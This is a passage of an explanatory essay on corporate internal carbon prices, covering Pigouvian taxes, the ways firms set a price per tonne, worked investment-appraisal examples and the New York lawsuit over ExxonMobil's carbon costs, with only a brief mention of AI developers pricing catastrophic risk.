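# How firms price harms the law leaves unpriced: internal carbon prices and the case of catastrophic AI risk

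## What it means for a firm to price a harm the law leaves free

An internal price is a price per unit of harm that a firm applies to itself, usually for carbon emissions. A company picks a figure, say $50 per tonne of greenhouse gas, and counts it as a cost when deciding whether to build a plant or renew a fleet of lorries, although no government charges it for those emissions. The tonnes are measured in CO2e, which converts methane and the other gases into their carbon dioxide equivalent. More than 1,700 companies reported an internal carbon price in 2024.

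A firm could price any harm it can count, not only carbon emissions, and a developer of advanced AI might try to price its own contribution to the risk of a catastrophe. But carbon is the harm that firms have priced for long enough to leave evidence, and the reasoning behind the practice comes from an older argument about pollution.

### The harm and the tax

Suppose a dye works empties its vats into a river, and a fishery downstream loses part of its catch. The works pays for cotton, wages and fuel, but nobody charges it for the lost fish. Economists call this loss an externality, a cost that an activity imposes on people who are not party to it and that the producer does not pay. Greenhouse gas emissions impose such costs on a larger scale. Outlook Business' *Carbon Pricing Now Covers Two-Thirds of Global GDP* lists some that the public ends up paying, including damaged crops, healthcare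 during heat waves and droughts, and property lost to floods and rising seas.

The standard remedy goes back to the English economist Arthur Cecil Pigou and his book *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). The state taxes each unit of an activity by the amount of harm that one more unit does. Suppose the first batch of cloth each week earns the dye works $1,000 and each further batch earns $100 less, so that the tenth earns $100 and the eleventh nothing. Without a tax, the works dyes ten batches. Each batch costs the fishery $350. The last three earn the works $600 in total but cost the fishery $1,050, so the two businesses together would be $450 better off without them. With a tax of $350 on each batch, the works stops at seven, because the seventh batch earns $400 and the eighth only $300.

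If π(q) is the firm's profit from producing q units and D(q) is the damage to others, the firm left to itself expands until π′(q) = 0. The total for everyone, profit minus damage, is highest where π′(q) = D′(q), the marginal damage, or harm from one more unit. A Pigouvian tax equals the marginal damage at that level of output. The tax is not meant to eliminate harm (seven batches still kill fish), and it does not by itself compensate the fishery, since the money goes to the treasury. It is attractive because the official who sets it needs to know the damage but not the dye trade. If a filter costs $150 a batch, the works will find that out and fit one.

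Governments have put a direct price on some carbon emissions. The World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026) counts 87 carbon taxes and permit markets, which cover just over 29% of the world's emissions at an average price of nearly $21 a tonne. Most of the remaining emissions carry no direct price.

### The firm as its own tax authority

A firm that sets an internal price does the official's job itself, putting a price on the harm it causes. CDP's *Carbon Pricing* (2025) uses a definition from a task force on financial disclosure, which describes an internal carbon price as a monetary value on emissions that an organisation uses internally to guide its decisions. CDP is the charity whose questionnaire most large companies use to report environmental data to investors, and nearly all the figures on internal carbon prices come from it.

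Saint-Gobain, a French maker of building materials quoted by CDP, adds a carbon price of €30 a tonne to the costs of its largest investments when it appraises them. The company reports that, because of this charge, a new plant in a developing country runs on gas instead of coal. No one collected the charge, which existed only in the appraisal, but by the company's account it affected the decision much as a tax would have.

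An internal price resembles a tax, but the firm's own management sets the rate, decides what it applies to, grants the exemptions and can abolish it the next year. A dye works that dislikes the river tax has to lobby a parliament to change it.

### Three meanings of "shadow price"

Saint-Gobain's €30 is what companies call a shadow price, and the term causes trouble because economists had already given it two other meanings.

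In optimisation, a shadow price is the value of relaxing a constraint by one unit. If a bakery's only oven runs day and night, and one more oven-hour would add $40 to the bakery's profit, the shadow price of oven time is $40. If the oven stands idle half the day, the shadow price is zero. Formally, if V(b) is the most profit the bakery can make with b hours of oven time, the shadow price is the derivative dV/db. A firm that has capped its own emissions has a shadow price of carbon in this sense, even if nobody there calculates it. It is the extra profit the firm could make if its cap allowed one more tonne.

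Cost-benefit analysts use "price" differently, to mean a value imputed to something that has no market or whose market price is misleading. Nobody buys an hour of lighter traffic, so a transport ministry infers its value from what travellers pay for faster trains. The social cost of carbon, an estimate of the monetary damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide, is also an imputed price.

In a company's finance department, "shadow price" usually means a figure per tonne used in calculations, such as investment appraisals, without any money moving. From here on, the term has only this accounting meaning. The three are easy to confuse partly because the accountant's figure can come from almost anywhere, such as an estimate of damage, the cost of keeping under the firm's own cap, or a guess about the carbon tax in 2035. The calculation is the same whichever source is used.

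### Pricing the damage or forecasting the bill

The source of the figure still matters, because a price per tonne can represent either the damage the tonne does to other people, which is what Pigou's tax charges for, or a forecast of what a future law will make the firm pay. A firm that uses a forecast is managing its own future costs, which it can do without any concern for the fishery.

A firm's internal carbon price can differ from the carbon tax it expects to pay, as it did at Vermilion Energy, a Canadian oil and gas producer. In a disclosure that CDP reprints, the company planned with C$30 a tonne in Canada and €20–30 in Europe, because governments there had announced or suggested prices at about that level. In the United States, it concluded from the government's statements that its operations would not face a carbon tax. A price based only on that forecast would have been zero, but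 Vermilion planned with $20, which it thought reasonable.

*Guidelines for setting a net zero-aligned internal carbon price* (2025), by the carbon credit marketplace Patch, the consultancy BCG and the University of Oxford research group Oxford Net Zero, gives a range of about $50 to $390 for the damage done by a tonne of carbon dioxide. It cites a central estimate of $185 from a 2022 paper in *Nature*, which is nine times Vermilion's American figure. Even in the European Union, where the guidelines put the permit price at around $75 a tonne, the central damage estimate is about two and a half times the legal price. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne from an American well does the same harm as a tonne from a French one, and a price based on damage is the same for both, even if the forecast legal price in one country is zero.

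This gives a rough way to tell which kind of price a firm holds. A damage price should be the same in every country and change with the science, while a forecast should differ by country and change with elections. Some evidence points to forecasts. Lyu, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Climate Into Corporate Finance*, followed about 2,000 listed companies from 2014 to 2021 and found that American firms became less likely to use an internal price after the United States announced in 2017 that it would leave the Paris Agreement. The harm from a tonne of emissions did not change that year, but fewer firms may have expected to pay for it. Weaker political support for climate action could also have reduced other motives, such as the wish to look responsible.

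Business groups often state the forecasting view openly. The World Business Council for Sustainable Development (WBCSD) describes a firm that ignores carbon prices as betting that they will stay negligible, and a firm with an internal price as making the opposite bet. On this view, an internal price is a hedge that loses money if no law is passed.

A high internal price does not show that a firm is pricing a harm the law leaves free, either. Volkswagen's internal price of about $500 a tonne, which Lyu and colleagues report from 2021 disclosures, is above the whole range of damage estimates in the guidelines. But the company was estimating a legal cost: it took the price from the penalties that EU law sets for a fleet that emits too much, and applied it only to new passenger cars for sale in Europe.

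### Five types of price, three scopes of emissions

CDP's questionnaire records five types of internal price, plus "other". The medians in the table come from Lyu and colleagues, who sorted the disclosures from 2014 to 2017 by hand because CDP did not yet ask companies which type they used.

| Type | What the firm does | Does money move? | Median price per tonne, 2014–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow price | Adds a notional cost per tonne when it compares projects or plans | No | $33 |
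| Implicit price | Divides the cost of its emission cuts, past or planned, by the tonnes they save | Only the spending on the cuts | $27 |
| Internal fee | Charges each unit's budget for the unit's emissions | Yes, inside the firm | $20–22 |
| Internal trading | Gives its units emission permits, which they trade with one another | Yes, between units | $20–22 |
| Offsets | Takes as its price the cost of credits for emission cuts or removals elsewhere | Yes, to outside sellers | $14 |

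The implicit price is unusual because it plays no part in the decision it is calculated from. A company that spent $1 million on better boilers and saved 20,000 tonnes has an implicit price of $50 a tonne, which it can work out years after buying the boilers. The figure may help with the next decision.

In practice the types overlap. The Canadian bank TD told CDP that it charges its business groups for their emissions, which makes its price an internal fee. But it sets the rate by what it pays for offsets, renewable energy certificates and the upkeep of its emissions inventory, and the rate fell from $10 to $8 after 2010 as the bank cut its emissions. Because the price tracks the bank's own costs, it is neither a damage price nor a forecast of law.

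A firm also has to decide which emissions its carbon price covers. Companies sort their emissions into three scopes under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, an accounting standard. Scope 1 is what comes out of the firm's own chimneys, boilers and vehicles. Scope 2 is what power stations and heating plants emit to make the energy the firm buys. Scope 3 is everything else along the chain, from the suppliers' factories to the customer who burns the fuel or drives the car, and it is often the largest part. According to CDP, investment and production decisions can change Scope 1 emissions, and energy purchasing can change Scope 2. Procurement can change the suppliers' share of Scope 3, and the design of new products can change the customers' share.

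Many firms charge themselves less for Scope 3 emissions. Klarna, the Swedish payments company, charges itself $200 a tonne on Scopes 1 and 2, $100 on business travel and $10 on the rest of Scope 3, according to Trellis' *How your company can set an internal carbon price*. A tonne does the same damage in any scope, so damage cannot explain the twentyfold gap. Klarna's reason is that it has more control over its own emissions, such as those from heating, than over a supplier's. A second argument for a lower Scope 3 price is that one company's Scope 3 emissions are another company's Scope 1. If the supplier and the buyer both charged themselves for the full damage, the same tonne would be charged for twice. At present most suppliers charge themselves nothing, so double charging is not yet much of a concern.

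### What the adoption figures count

Patch, BCG and Oxford Net Zero report that 1,753 companies in 56 countries used an internal carbon price in 2024, up 89% from 927 in 2021. Nearly half of the world's 500 largest companies are among them.

*Integrating climate with financials internal carbon pricing*, by Kwan, Amorim and colleagues, reports that 14% of the companies that answer CDP's questionnaire use an internal carbon price. CDP's count of more than 3,600 companies for 2022 includes firms that expected to adopt a price within two years, and only 1,203 reported using one that year. By 2024 the number using one had risen to 1,753, so many of those plans were not carried out, unless a change in which companies answer the questionnaire hides the adoptions.

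The World Bank's *State and Trends of Carbon Pricing 2025* (2025) reports that almost two-thirds of the companies that disclosed their type of internal carbon price in 2024 used a shadow price, 15% an internal fee and 13% an implicit price. A company may report more than one type. Changemakr Asia's *Microsoft, Autodesk and SwissRe among companies with highest internal carbon fees* puts the number that levied a fee in 2024 at fewer than 600. The number could be much lower, since 15% of 1,753 would be about 260. Either way, most of the companies in the headline number do not reduce any manager's budget when emissions rise.

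A shadow price can still change a decision, as Saint-Gobain's did, but whether it does depends partly on its level and on how the firm uses it. The count of 1,753 firms reflects neither. About a quarter of the companies in the World Bank data used less than $20 a tonne, which would affect few large projects. CDP ranks the uses from weak to strong. At the weak end, a firm only tracks the carbon prices it has to pay by law, with no direct effect on its decisions. Stronger uses are, in order, mentioning carbon in the discussion, adding it to the cost calculation, and making it a test that a project must pass. At the strong end, the firm collects fees and spends them on cutting emissions. Practitioners told Kwan and colleagues that their coworkers often see a shadow price as "not real money".

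Most development banks, the public lenders that finance power stations and roads in poorer countries, use a shadow price. Guidelines from Patch, BCG and Oxford Net Zero give a rare figure for how often such a price matters, reporting that it has materially affected fewer than 5% of the banks' investment proposals. Patch sells carbon credits and so gains when firms move from shadow prices to fees that they can spend on credits, but the guidelines cite a 2023 article in the journal *Global Policy* for the figure. They add that the banks often set their prices too low for a path to net zero emissions. The figure would also miss any proposals that sponsors never submitted for appraisal because they knew the price would apply.

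## How firms choose the price of a tonne of carbon

Most companies set their carbon price in one of five ways. They estimate the damage a tonne does, copy or forecast the price in a carbon market, calculate the cost of the cuts their own target requires, use the price of offsets, or divide the money they want to raise by their tonnes of emissions. For the same company in the same year, these methods can give anything from $5 to several hundred dollars a tonne, so the price depends largely on the method.

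### The damage from one more tonne

Economists estimate the social cost of carbon by running a model twice. The first run projects population, output, emissions and temperature over the coming centuries. The second adds a small pulse of carbon dioxide this year and changes nothing else. The social cost of carbon is the difference in damage between the two runs, converted into today's money and divided by the number of tonnes in the pulse.

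A short calculation gives a rough estimate of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide. Climate scientists estimate that a trillion tonnes warms the planet by about 0.45°C, so one tonne warms it by about 0.45 trillionths of a degree, and that warming lasts for centuries. If each degree costs the world 2% of its output, and output is $100 trillion a year, then a degree costs $2 trillion a year and a tonne costs about 90 cents a year.

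Suppose output grows by 1.5% a year and the damage grows with it. To add up the damage over all future years, the economist needs a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a future dollar counts for less than a present one. If D is the damage in the first year, g its growth rate and r the discount rate, the discounted total is D/(r − g). At a discount rate of 3%, the tonne costs 0.90/0.015, or $60. At 2%, it costs 0.90/0.005, or $180, three times as much.

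The large models behave much the same way. The 2022 *Nature* paper behind the central estimate of $185 used a discount rate of 2%. Its model gave $80 at 3% and $308 at 1.5%. Climate measurements can't fully settle the disagreement over the rate, because part of it is ethical. A common formula is r = ρ + ηg, where ρ is the discount applied to harm merely because it comes later, and η measures how much less an extra dollar is worth to richer people. With growth (g) of 1.5%, someone who sets ρ at 0.2% and η at 1.24 gets a rate of about 2%. Someone who sets ρ at 1.5% and η at 1 gets 3%, and so gives much less weight to people born in the next century.

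Damages are the other large source of spread. In the *Nature* paper, heat deaths and farming losses make up $174 of the $185. To count the deaths, the model uses a money value for preventing one, which economists infer from what people pay to avoid small risks. The model leaves out conflict, lost species and slower work in the heat. A 2024 working paper by the economists Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig compared world output with swings in global temperature, whereas most earlier work had compared each country's output with its own weather. They found that one extra degree lowers world output by about 12%, and put the social cost of carbon above $1,000. Using 12% instead of 2% in the rough version, with r at 2%, gives $1,080.

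In a 2024 paper, Frances Moore and colleagues combined 1,823 published estimates of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide with a survey of the researchers who had made them. After correcting for choices that the surveyed experts thought biased the published estimates downwards, they reached a mean of $283 a tonne, with 90% of their distribution between $32 and $874. A firm that wants to base its price on damage can therefore defend almost any figure from about $30 up.

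Some firms avoid the choice by using a government's number, but the American one changed twice and was then withdrawn, all within eight years. The first Trump administration counted only damage inside the United States, discounted it at up to 7%, and got between $1 and $7 a tonne. The Biden administration returned to worldwide damage and used $51 from 2021. In 2023 its Environmental Protection Agency raised the central estimate to about $190. The agency's work with a discount rate of 1.5% is also the source of the $390 at the top of the range that Patch, BCG and Oxford Net Zero give. In January 2025 an executive order disbanded the group that maintained the official estimate and withdrew its figures. That May the White House budget office told agencies not to put a money value on greenhouse gases in their analyses unless a statute requires one.

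The social cost of carbon does not depend on what it costs a firm to cut emissions, what the law charges or whether the business could survive the price. This makes it attractive as a measure of harm, but is probably also why few firms apply it in full. Autodesk, an American maker of design software, raised its fee from $10 a tonne in fiscal year 2022 to $33 in 2025. The guidelines describe the increases as a commitment to align with the rising social cost of carbon, but $33 is still below even the 2021 figure of $51.

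### The price in a carbon market

In a carbon market, the government caps emissions, issues permits up to the cap and lets firms trade them. The price settles near the cost of the most expensive cut that firms must make to stay under the cap. A firm that adopts this price can look it up in a market report. S&P Global, which assesses commodity prices, put European Union permits for December 2026 at €73.67 a tonne on 9 April 2026.

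The European permit price depends on the emissions cap, which politicians set. According to S&P Global, the price rose after the European Commission proposed to stop cancelling surplus permits in its reserve, because the proposal eased traders' worries about policy. The damage done by a tonne of carbon had not changed. A firm outside the EU that copies the European price is therefore adopting the result of political decisions that do not bind it, though it may have good reason to if it sells in Europe or expects its own government to follow.

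Today's permit price suits a decision whose effects end soon, such as a contract for next year's electricity, but not an investment in a cement kiln that may run for forty years. WBCSD's *How internal carbon pricing can support capital allocation and risk management* argues that a fixed price misstates the risk for long-lived assets, and recommends a price that rises over time or several prices for different scenarios. The firm then has to forecast climate policy decades ahead, and nobody can check that forecast when the firm makes the decision.

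Firms' internal carbon prices seem to follow the law, at least in part. Bento, Gianfrate and Aldy, in *National Climate Policies and Corporate Internal Carbon Pricing*, took 380 internal prices that companies disclosed between 2015 and 2017. They matched each firm based in a country with a carbon tax or permit market to a firm based in a country without one, using size, board, industry and national institutions. The average internal price was $48 a tonne for firms in countries with a carbon price and $22 for their counterparts, a gap of about $27.

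The gap is hard to explain if firms price only damage. It fits better, though not perfectly, if they are forecasting legal costs. Among firms that earned at least three quarters of their revenue at home, the gap shrank to $16 and was only weakly significant, although those firms are the most exposed to home law. That sample had only 171 prices, so the drop could be noise. It could also mean that some of the $27 reflects other differences between, say, large European multinationals and their matches abroad. Bento and colleagues also found that internal prices mostly exceeded the national carbon price, perhaps because firms expected the national price to rise or counted the cost of other regulations.

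### The cost of meeting a target

A company that has promised to cut its emissions can ask what price would make its managers deliver the cut. It lists the available measures, works out the cost per tonne of each and sorts them from cheapest to dearest. The result is a marginal abatement cost curve. Take a factory that has promised to save 40,000 tonnes a year and has four options:

| Measure | Tonnes saved a year | Cost per tonne |
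|---|---|---|
| Better lighting and insulation | 10,000 | −$40 |
| Heat recovery | 15,000 | $20 |
| Electric boilers | 15,000 | $90 |
| Hydrogen furnace | 20,000 | $300 |

The lighting has a negative cost because it saves more on electricity than it costs. The factory needs the first three measures to reach 40,000 tonnes. Managers who compare costs with an internal price will buy the boilers only if that price is at least $90, so $90 is the price consistent with the target. If the factory raises the target to 45,000 tonnes, it also needs the hydrogen furnace, and the price rises to $300.

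The implicit price that many companies report can be much lower than this. If the factory divides the total cost of its three measures by the tonnes they save, it gets an average of about $31, because the cheap measures lower the average. At $31 a manager would reject the boilers and the factory would miss its target. Companies don't have to disclose whether their implicit price is the average or the cost of the last measure. Costs like those in the table are realistic, since WBCSD reports that actual abatement costs are often above €50–100 a tonne.

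Two firms use prices near or above $300 a tonne. Anglian Water, an English utility, values carbon at about £300 a tonne in a £2 billion investment programme, according to Lyu and colleagues. BCG says in guidelines it co-wrote that it charges business units more than $300 a tonne if they miss their travel budgets, and $35 if they do well against them. The $300 reflects the cost of sustainable aviation fuel, one of the few ways to cut a flight's emissions without cancelling it.

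The same reasoning applies to the whole world. The guidelines cite a 2018 figure from the United Nations' climate panel, $135 a tonne, as the cost of holding warming to 1.5°C. They also use a rule from the economist Harold Hotelling's 1931 study of mines. If the world can emit only a fixed number of further tonnes, each tonne emitted today leaves one fewer to emit later, like coal taken from a seam. The price should then rise at about the rate of interest, because otherwise it would be profitable to use up the allowance early. At 5% interest, a price of $50 today becomes about $169 in 25 years.

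A target price needs no estimate of damage, and so avoids the dispute over discount rates, because whoever chose the target has already judged how much warming is tolerable. But a firm can set itself an easy target and get a low price that looks rigorous. The price also falls when cleaner boilers get cheaper, even though a tonne of carbon does as much harm as before. That fall is correct if the price is meant to cut emissions at the lowest cost, but not if it is meant to measure harm.

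### The price of an offset

A firm that buys a credit to offset each tonne it emits, perhaps from a landowner who agrees not to fell a forest, can use the cost of the credit as its internal price. This method needs no model, but it gives the lowest prices of the five types in the panel of Lyu and colleagues. The median was about $14 a tonne, and a quarter of the prices were below $2.50.

There is a serious argument for a low price here. If a firm can cancel a tonne of carbon by buying a $14 credit, preventing the harm costs $14. Likewise, the dye works had no reason to pay $350 for dead fish when it could fit a filter for $150 a batch. But the argument depends on each credit cancelling a real tonne. If only one in four does, the firm must buy four credits to cancel one tonne, and the price is $56.

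Credit prices suggest that buyers doubt the quality of many credits. The World Bank's *State and Trends of Carbon Pricing 2026* (2026) records that prices slipped during 2025, while highly rated forest projects and credits that international airlines may use kept a premium. Royal Bank of Canada's offset price rose from C$0.44 a tonne in 2019 to C$10.49 in 2021, which Lyu and colleagues attribute to the rising cost of high-quality credits. BCG's $35 rate is the average cost of its present credits, and it expects to pay $80 in 2030, when it will buy only high-quality removals. When a firm bases its carbon price on what it pays for credits, the price depends on the quality it insists on, so a firm that buys low-quality credits will report a very low price for carbon.

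### Working back from a budget

Some firms decide how much they want to raise for a climate fund and divide it by their emissions. A company that wants $3 million a year and emits 100,000 tonnes charges $30 a tonne. This is the easiest price to get a finance director to approve, because the director only has to agree to the $3 million. When emissions halve, the company has to halve the fund or double the price.

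A more formal version sets the price at a small percentage of profit per tonne of emissions. Patch, BCG and Oxford Net Zero show that 1% of profit comes to $5 a tonne in transport but $210 to $315 in technology and financial services. The method therefore sets the lowest prices in industries that earn the least profit per tonne, which tend to be those that emit the most. An economist would want the opposite, since a haulier has far more emissions to cut than a bank.

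Actual fees tend to follow the same pattern. Changemakr Asia reports that in a survey of more than 220 companies by the research firm Carbon Capital Lab, those with high profits per tonne tended to set higher fees. Microsoft charges $100 a tonne on business travel but $15 on its other emissions. The reinsurer Swiss Re charges $134 on travel and on Scopes 1 and 2. The survey's averages probably overstate what firms pay, since they use each company's highest fee. Across all types of price, Lyu and colleagues found the highest industry average in health care, at about $118, compared with $32 to $42 in energy, basic materials and utilities. Technology was also in that lower group, so ability to pay is at best part of the explanation.

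### Four carmakers

Lyu and colleagues compare Volkswagen's internal carbon price with those of three other carmakers in the 2021 disclosures. The four make similar products, but their carbon prices differ widely.

| Company | Price per tonne | Where the price comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | About $500 | EU penalties on fleets that emit too much |
| Nissan | About $194 | Reductions the company could get from its investments |
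| Ford | About $32 | EU permit price, followed as it moves |
| Hyundai | About $30, rising to about $100 by 2050 | Forecasts of carbon markets and regulation |

The EU's penalty for excess fleet emissions is enough to explain a carbon price as high as Volkswagen's. A carmaker pays €95 per car for each gram of CO2 per kilometre by which its fleet exceeds the limit. Over 200,000 kilometres, one gram per kilometre adds up to 0.2 tonnes, so the fine works out at €475 a tonne. If the car lasts somewhat longer, the fine is about $500 a tonne at the exchange rates of the time. Volkswagen may have used other assumptions.

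Ford's $32 also comes from EU law, through the permit market for factories. Ford runs an internal trading system among its European plants, so its price applies to emissions from making cars, while Volkswagen's applies to emissions from driving them. EU law charges about sixteen times as much for a tonne emitted by driving, and each company copied the charge for the emissions it chose to price.

Ford's method would now give a much higher price, since the April 2026 permit price is more than twice Ford's $32. Hyundai applies its forecast to all its business units worldwide. The forecast price rises in a straight line, so its growth rate falls from about 8% in the first year to less than 2.5% a year at the end, whereas Hotelling's rule would keep the rate constant. Nissan's $194 is the closest of the four to the central damage estimate of $185, but only by coincidence. Nissan worked from the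 yield of its own investments, and none of the four prices was based on the damage.

### What a typical firm charges itself

The whole panel has 2,157 yearly prices from 697 companies between 2014 and 2021. The mean price is $49.34 a tonne and the median is $28.56. A few firms set very high prices, which pull up the mean. The middle half of the prices are between about $11 and $56. A quarter of the internal fees are under $6.

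Newer data are more limited. The median price across companies that reported to CDP in 2020 was $25, according to CDP's *Nearly half of world's biggest companies factoring cost of carbon into business*. Roughly the bottom quarter of prices lay below $11 in the panel and below $20 in the World Bank's data for 2024. If the two groups of companies are comparable, the low end has risen, though neither figure is adjusted for inflation.

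The share of the damage that these prices cover depends on the estimate of damage:

| Benchmark per tonne | Median price ($28.56) as a share | Mean price ($49.34) as a share |
|---|---|---|
| $51, US government, 2021 | 56% | 97% |
| $185, *Nature*, 2022 | 15% | 27% |
| $283, Moore and colleagues, 2024 | 10% | 17% |
| $390, US Environmental Protection Agency at 1.5%, 2023 | 7% | 13% |
| About $75, EU permit price, 2025 | 38% | 66% |

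A typical firm with an internal carbon price charges itself about a seventh of the central estimate of the damage a tonne causes. The median shadow price covers 18% of that estimate, and the median fee covers about 11%.

The comparison with the EU price is unfair to firms in one respect, because permits were far cheaper for most of the years in the panel. Ford's $32 is a fair guide to the price of a permit near the end of the panel, and the median internal price was close to that. Internal prices also look higher when compared with what governments charge in general. The World Bank puts the average direct carbon price worldwide at nearly $21, after doubling in a decade. The typical company that prices carbon was already using a higher price years ago, though usually without any money changing hands.

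These shares cover only companies that have set a price. In three quarters of the yearly records that Lyu and colleagues examined, the company had no internal carbon price.

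## Shadow prices in investment decisions

No one pays a shadow price, so it can cut emissions only by changing a decision, usually about an investment such as a factory, a pipeline or a fleet of ships. Before investing, the firm compares what the project costs now with what it expects the project to earn over many years, and it counts the carbon price as another cost.

### A factory with and without a carbon price

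Firms make the comparison by calculating a project's net present value, which is the sum of its future cash flows, discounted to today, minus its initial cost. They discount because money in hand can earn a return in the meantime. At a discount rate of 8%, $18 million due next year is worth $16.7 million today, and $18 million due in ten years is worth $8.3 million. If the net present value is positive, the project earns more than 8% a year and the firm should build it. If it is negative, the firm would do better to put the money elsewhere.

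A hypothetical factory costs $100 million, earns $18 million a year for ten years and emits 200,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. At a discount rate of 8%, a dollar a year for ten years is worth $6.71 today. The earnings are worth 18 × 6.71, or $120.8 million, so the net present value is about $20.8 million. To apply a shadow price of p dollars a tonne, the firm subtracts the carbon cost from each year's earnings before discounting them. In millions of dollars, the net present value becomes 6.71 × (18 − 0.2p) − 100.

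| Price per tonne | Carbon cost a year | Earnings a year after carbon | Net present value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $18 million | +$20.8 million |
| $15 | $3 million | $15 million | +$0.7 million |
| $30 | $6 million | $12 million | −$19.5 million |
| $185 | $37 million | −$19 million | −$227.5 million |

The factory stops being worth building at an internal carbon price of about $15.50 a tonne. A firm in the bottom quarter of internal prices, which charges itself less than about $11, would build it, while a firm with the median shadow price of $33 would not. At the central damage estimate of $185 a tonne, the factory does twice as much harm each year as it earns.

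Since nobody collects the charge, a firm that rejects the factory at $30 gives up $20.8 million of real value. It expects to lose nothing only if the $30 is a forecast of a tax it would have to pay if it built the factory.

An internal carbon price can also change the design of a project that goes ahead. Suppose an $8 million heat-recovery unit would halve the factory's emissions. Without a carbon price, the firm would gain nothing from the unit. At $15 a tonne, the unit saves $1.5 million a year in carbon costs, which is worth $10.1 million today, so it raises the factory's net present value from $0.7 million to $2.7 million. The unit is worth fitting at any carbon price above about $12, and with it the factory is still worth building at prices up to about $19. Saint-Gobain similarly chose gas over coal because of its €30 carbon price.

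A single figure doesn't show how the price changes over time. If the price starts at $15 and rises by 5% a year, the factory's value falls from +$0.7 million to about −$3.8 million, so two firms that both report "$15 a tonne" could reach opposite decisions about the same factory.

### How a project gets past the price

A shadow price is easy to include in a calculation, but a company can apply it in ways that give it little effect. The simplest is to make it optional. If the team proposing a factory decides whether to include a carbon cost, it has the least reason to include one when the cost would lead the company to reject the project.

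A firm that wants to save effort by running the carbon calculation on only some projects should pick those that would emit the most carbon. If it tests only marginal projects, those with a value close to zero, it can miss projects where a carbon price would change the decision. The factory's value before any carbon price is $20.8 million, a fifth of its cost, so it does not look marginal, yet a price of $16 a tonne is enough to reverse the decision. An office refurbishment worth $1 million would be tested, but it would pass because it emits almost nothing.

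Changes to other assumptions can also offset the price. At $30 a tonne the factory is $19.5 million short, but it passes again if the team forecasts earnings of $21 million a year instead of $18 million, or expects the plant to last fifteen years instead of ten. This can happen without any cheating, because sales a decade ahead are a guess, and people who believe in a project will tend to look hard for reasons to raise the guess once a new cost has appeared. A board that sees only the final value can't tell that the assumptions were changed.

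Suppose the factory makes a fuel, and its customers emit another 1.8 million tonnes a year by burning it. Total emissions are now ten times as large, so the decision flips at $1.55 a tonne instead of $15.50. There are reasons to leave these tonnes out, since the customers might buy the same fuel from someone else or might already pay a carbon tax on it. But where they pay no carbon tax, an appraisal that counts only the factory's own emissions counts a tenth of the harm.

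Finally, senior managers may approve a project that fails the test, perhaps to enter a new market or keep a large customer. The rule still has some effect if someone has to sign for each exception. To judge its effect, outsiders would need to know how often exceptions are made, and companies rarely publish that number.

### ExxonMobil's two carbon prices

Companies seldom show outsiders their investment appraisals, and the fullest public record of a shadow price in use comes from a lawsuit. In 2018 New York's attorney general sued ExxonMobil, alleging that it had deceived investors about how it accounted for future climate regulation. The trial judge in *People v Exxon Mobil Corp* (Ostrager, 2019) heard eighteen witnesses over twelve days and examined the company's internal planning models.

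The dispute began in 2013, when shareholders asked whether future climate laws would leave ExxonMobil with "stranded" assets, such as oil reserves it could no longer sell at a profit. Two groups withdrew their shareholder proposals after the company agreed to explain its planning. It published two reports in March 2014.

By then ExxonMobil had been using two carbon prices for years, and separate teams set them. The team that wrote its annual energy forecast used a "proxy cost" of carbon, which stood in for every policy that might reduce the use of oil and gas, including carbon taxes, emission standards and rules that favour renewable power. It was about $60 a tonne by 2030 and $80 by 2040 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, and about $30 by 2040 in China and Mexico.

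The proxy cost affected projects through the price of oil. A higher proxy cost lowered the forecast of demand. The company compared demand with its forecast of supply to help choose an oil price for each future year, and planners used that price to estimate what a new project would earn. In the factory example, a cost of this kind would reduce the $18 million, but the calculation would leave out the factory's 200,000 tonnes.

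A different planning group set the greenhouse gas (GHG) cost. This one entered a project's budget as an operating expense, as the $15 and $30 do in the example. It was generally lower than the proxy cost because it covered only what a government might charge the producer directly. A petrol tax, for instance, reduces demand for oil, but drivers pay it, so it does not belong in an oilfield's budget. Each year the company sent about 150 business units a confidential guide with default GHG costs and told planners to replace the defaults where they had better local information.

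Suppose two oilfields produce the same amount of oil, but one emits three times as much greenhouse gas per barrel. A lower oil price takes the same revenue from both, so the proxy cost gives planners no reason to prefer the cleaner field. Only the GHG cost distinguishes between them, but it was the lower of the two figures, and planners could replace it.

In Alberta, the Canadian province where ExxonMobil extracts oil from tar-like sands, the company's models for 2015 to 2017 used the local carbon law instead of its default price. The law charged for only a percentage of a site's emissions, and at a lower price than the default. The judge asked a planner whether, in the end, "someone who is in charge tells you what to use", and the planner agreed. Rex Tillerson, then chief executive, testified that he had deliberately given units this flexibility. He also thought that Alberta's government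 did not want to put the oil sands out of business.

### The state's case

The New York Attorney General's office (2019) argued in its post-trial brief that investors thought project budgets used the published $80 cost, when they used far less. Tillerson had told the 2016 shareholders' meeting that the company's carbon price "gets put into all of our economic models". Notes for an internal presentation in May 2014 acknowledged that the two reports had implied the same thing.

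The office's most striking example was Kearl, an oil sands project on which ExxonMobil had spent tens of billions of dollars. One model of the project applied $24.30 a tonne to 20% of its emissions, or $4.86 for each tonne emitted, and held that rate flat until 2065. Using the published prices would have raised the project's projected costs by more than $11.5 billion. That sum is undiscounted, and most of the added cost comes late in the period. At an 8% discount rate, a dollar of cost in 2040 is worth about 15 cents in 2015, so the effect on net present value would have been much smaller.

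According to the office, planners first tried the higher prices in Alberta. Internal documents then described "massive GHG costs" and the risk of large write-downs of reserves, and the company moved to an "alternate methodology" based on existing law. For a nearly $850 million expansion of a chemical plant in Texas, it used no carbon cost.

The office also doubted that the proxy cost had much effect on projects through the oil price. ExxonMobil's assumed oil prices stayed flat while the proxy cost rose to $80, and the former head of corporate planning testified that he could not identify a specific link between the two. If the office was right, the carbon price shareholders had heard about had little effect on projects by either route.

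### ExxonMobil's reply

In *Exxon Mobil Corporation's Pre-Trial Memorandum* (2019), ExxonMobil answered that the two prices served different purposes and did not need to match. In its 2014 report, the company had promised to include GHG costs in funding requests only "where appropriate" and warned that it does not publish the economic basis of its investments. It argued that applying the defaults everywhere would have made the appraisals worse, because some projects already accounted for regulation through their environmental permits and a default carbon cost would have counted that burden twice.

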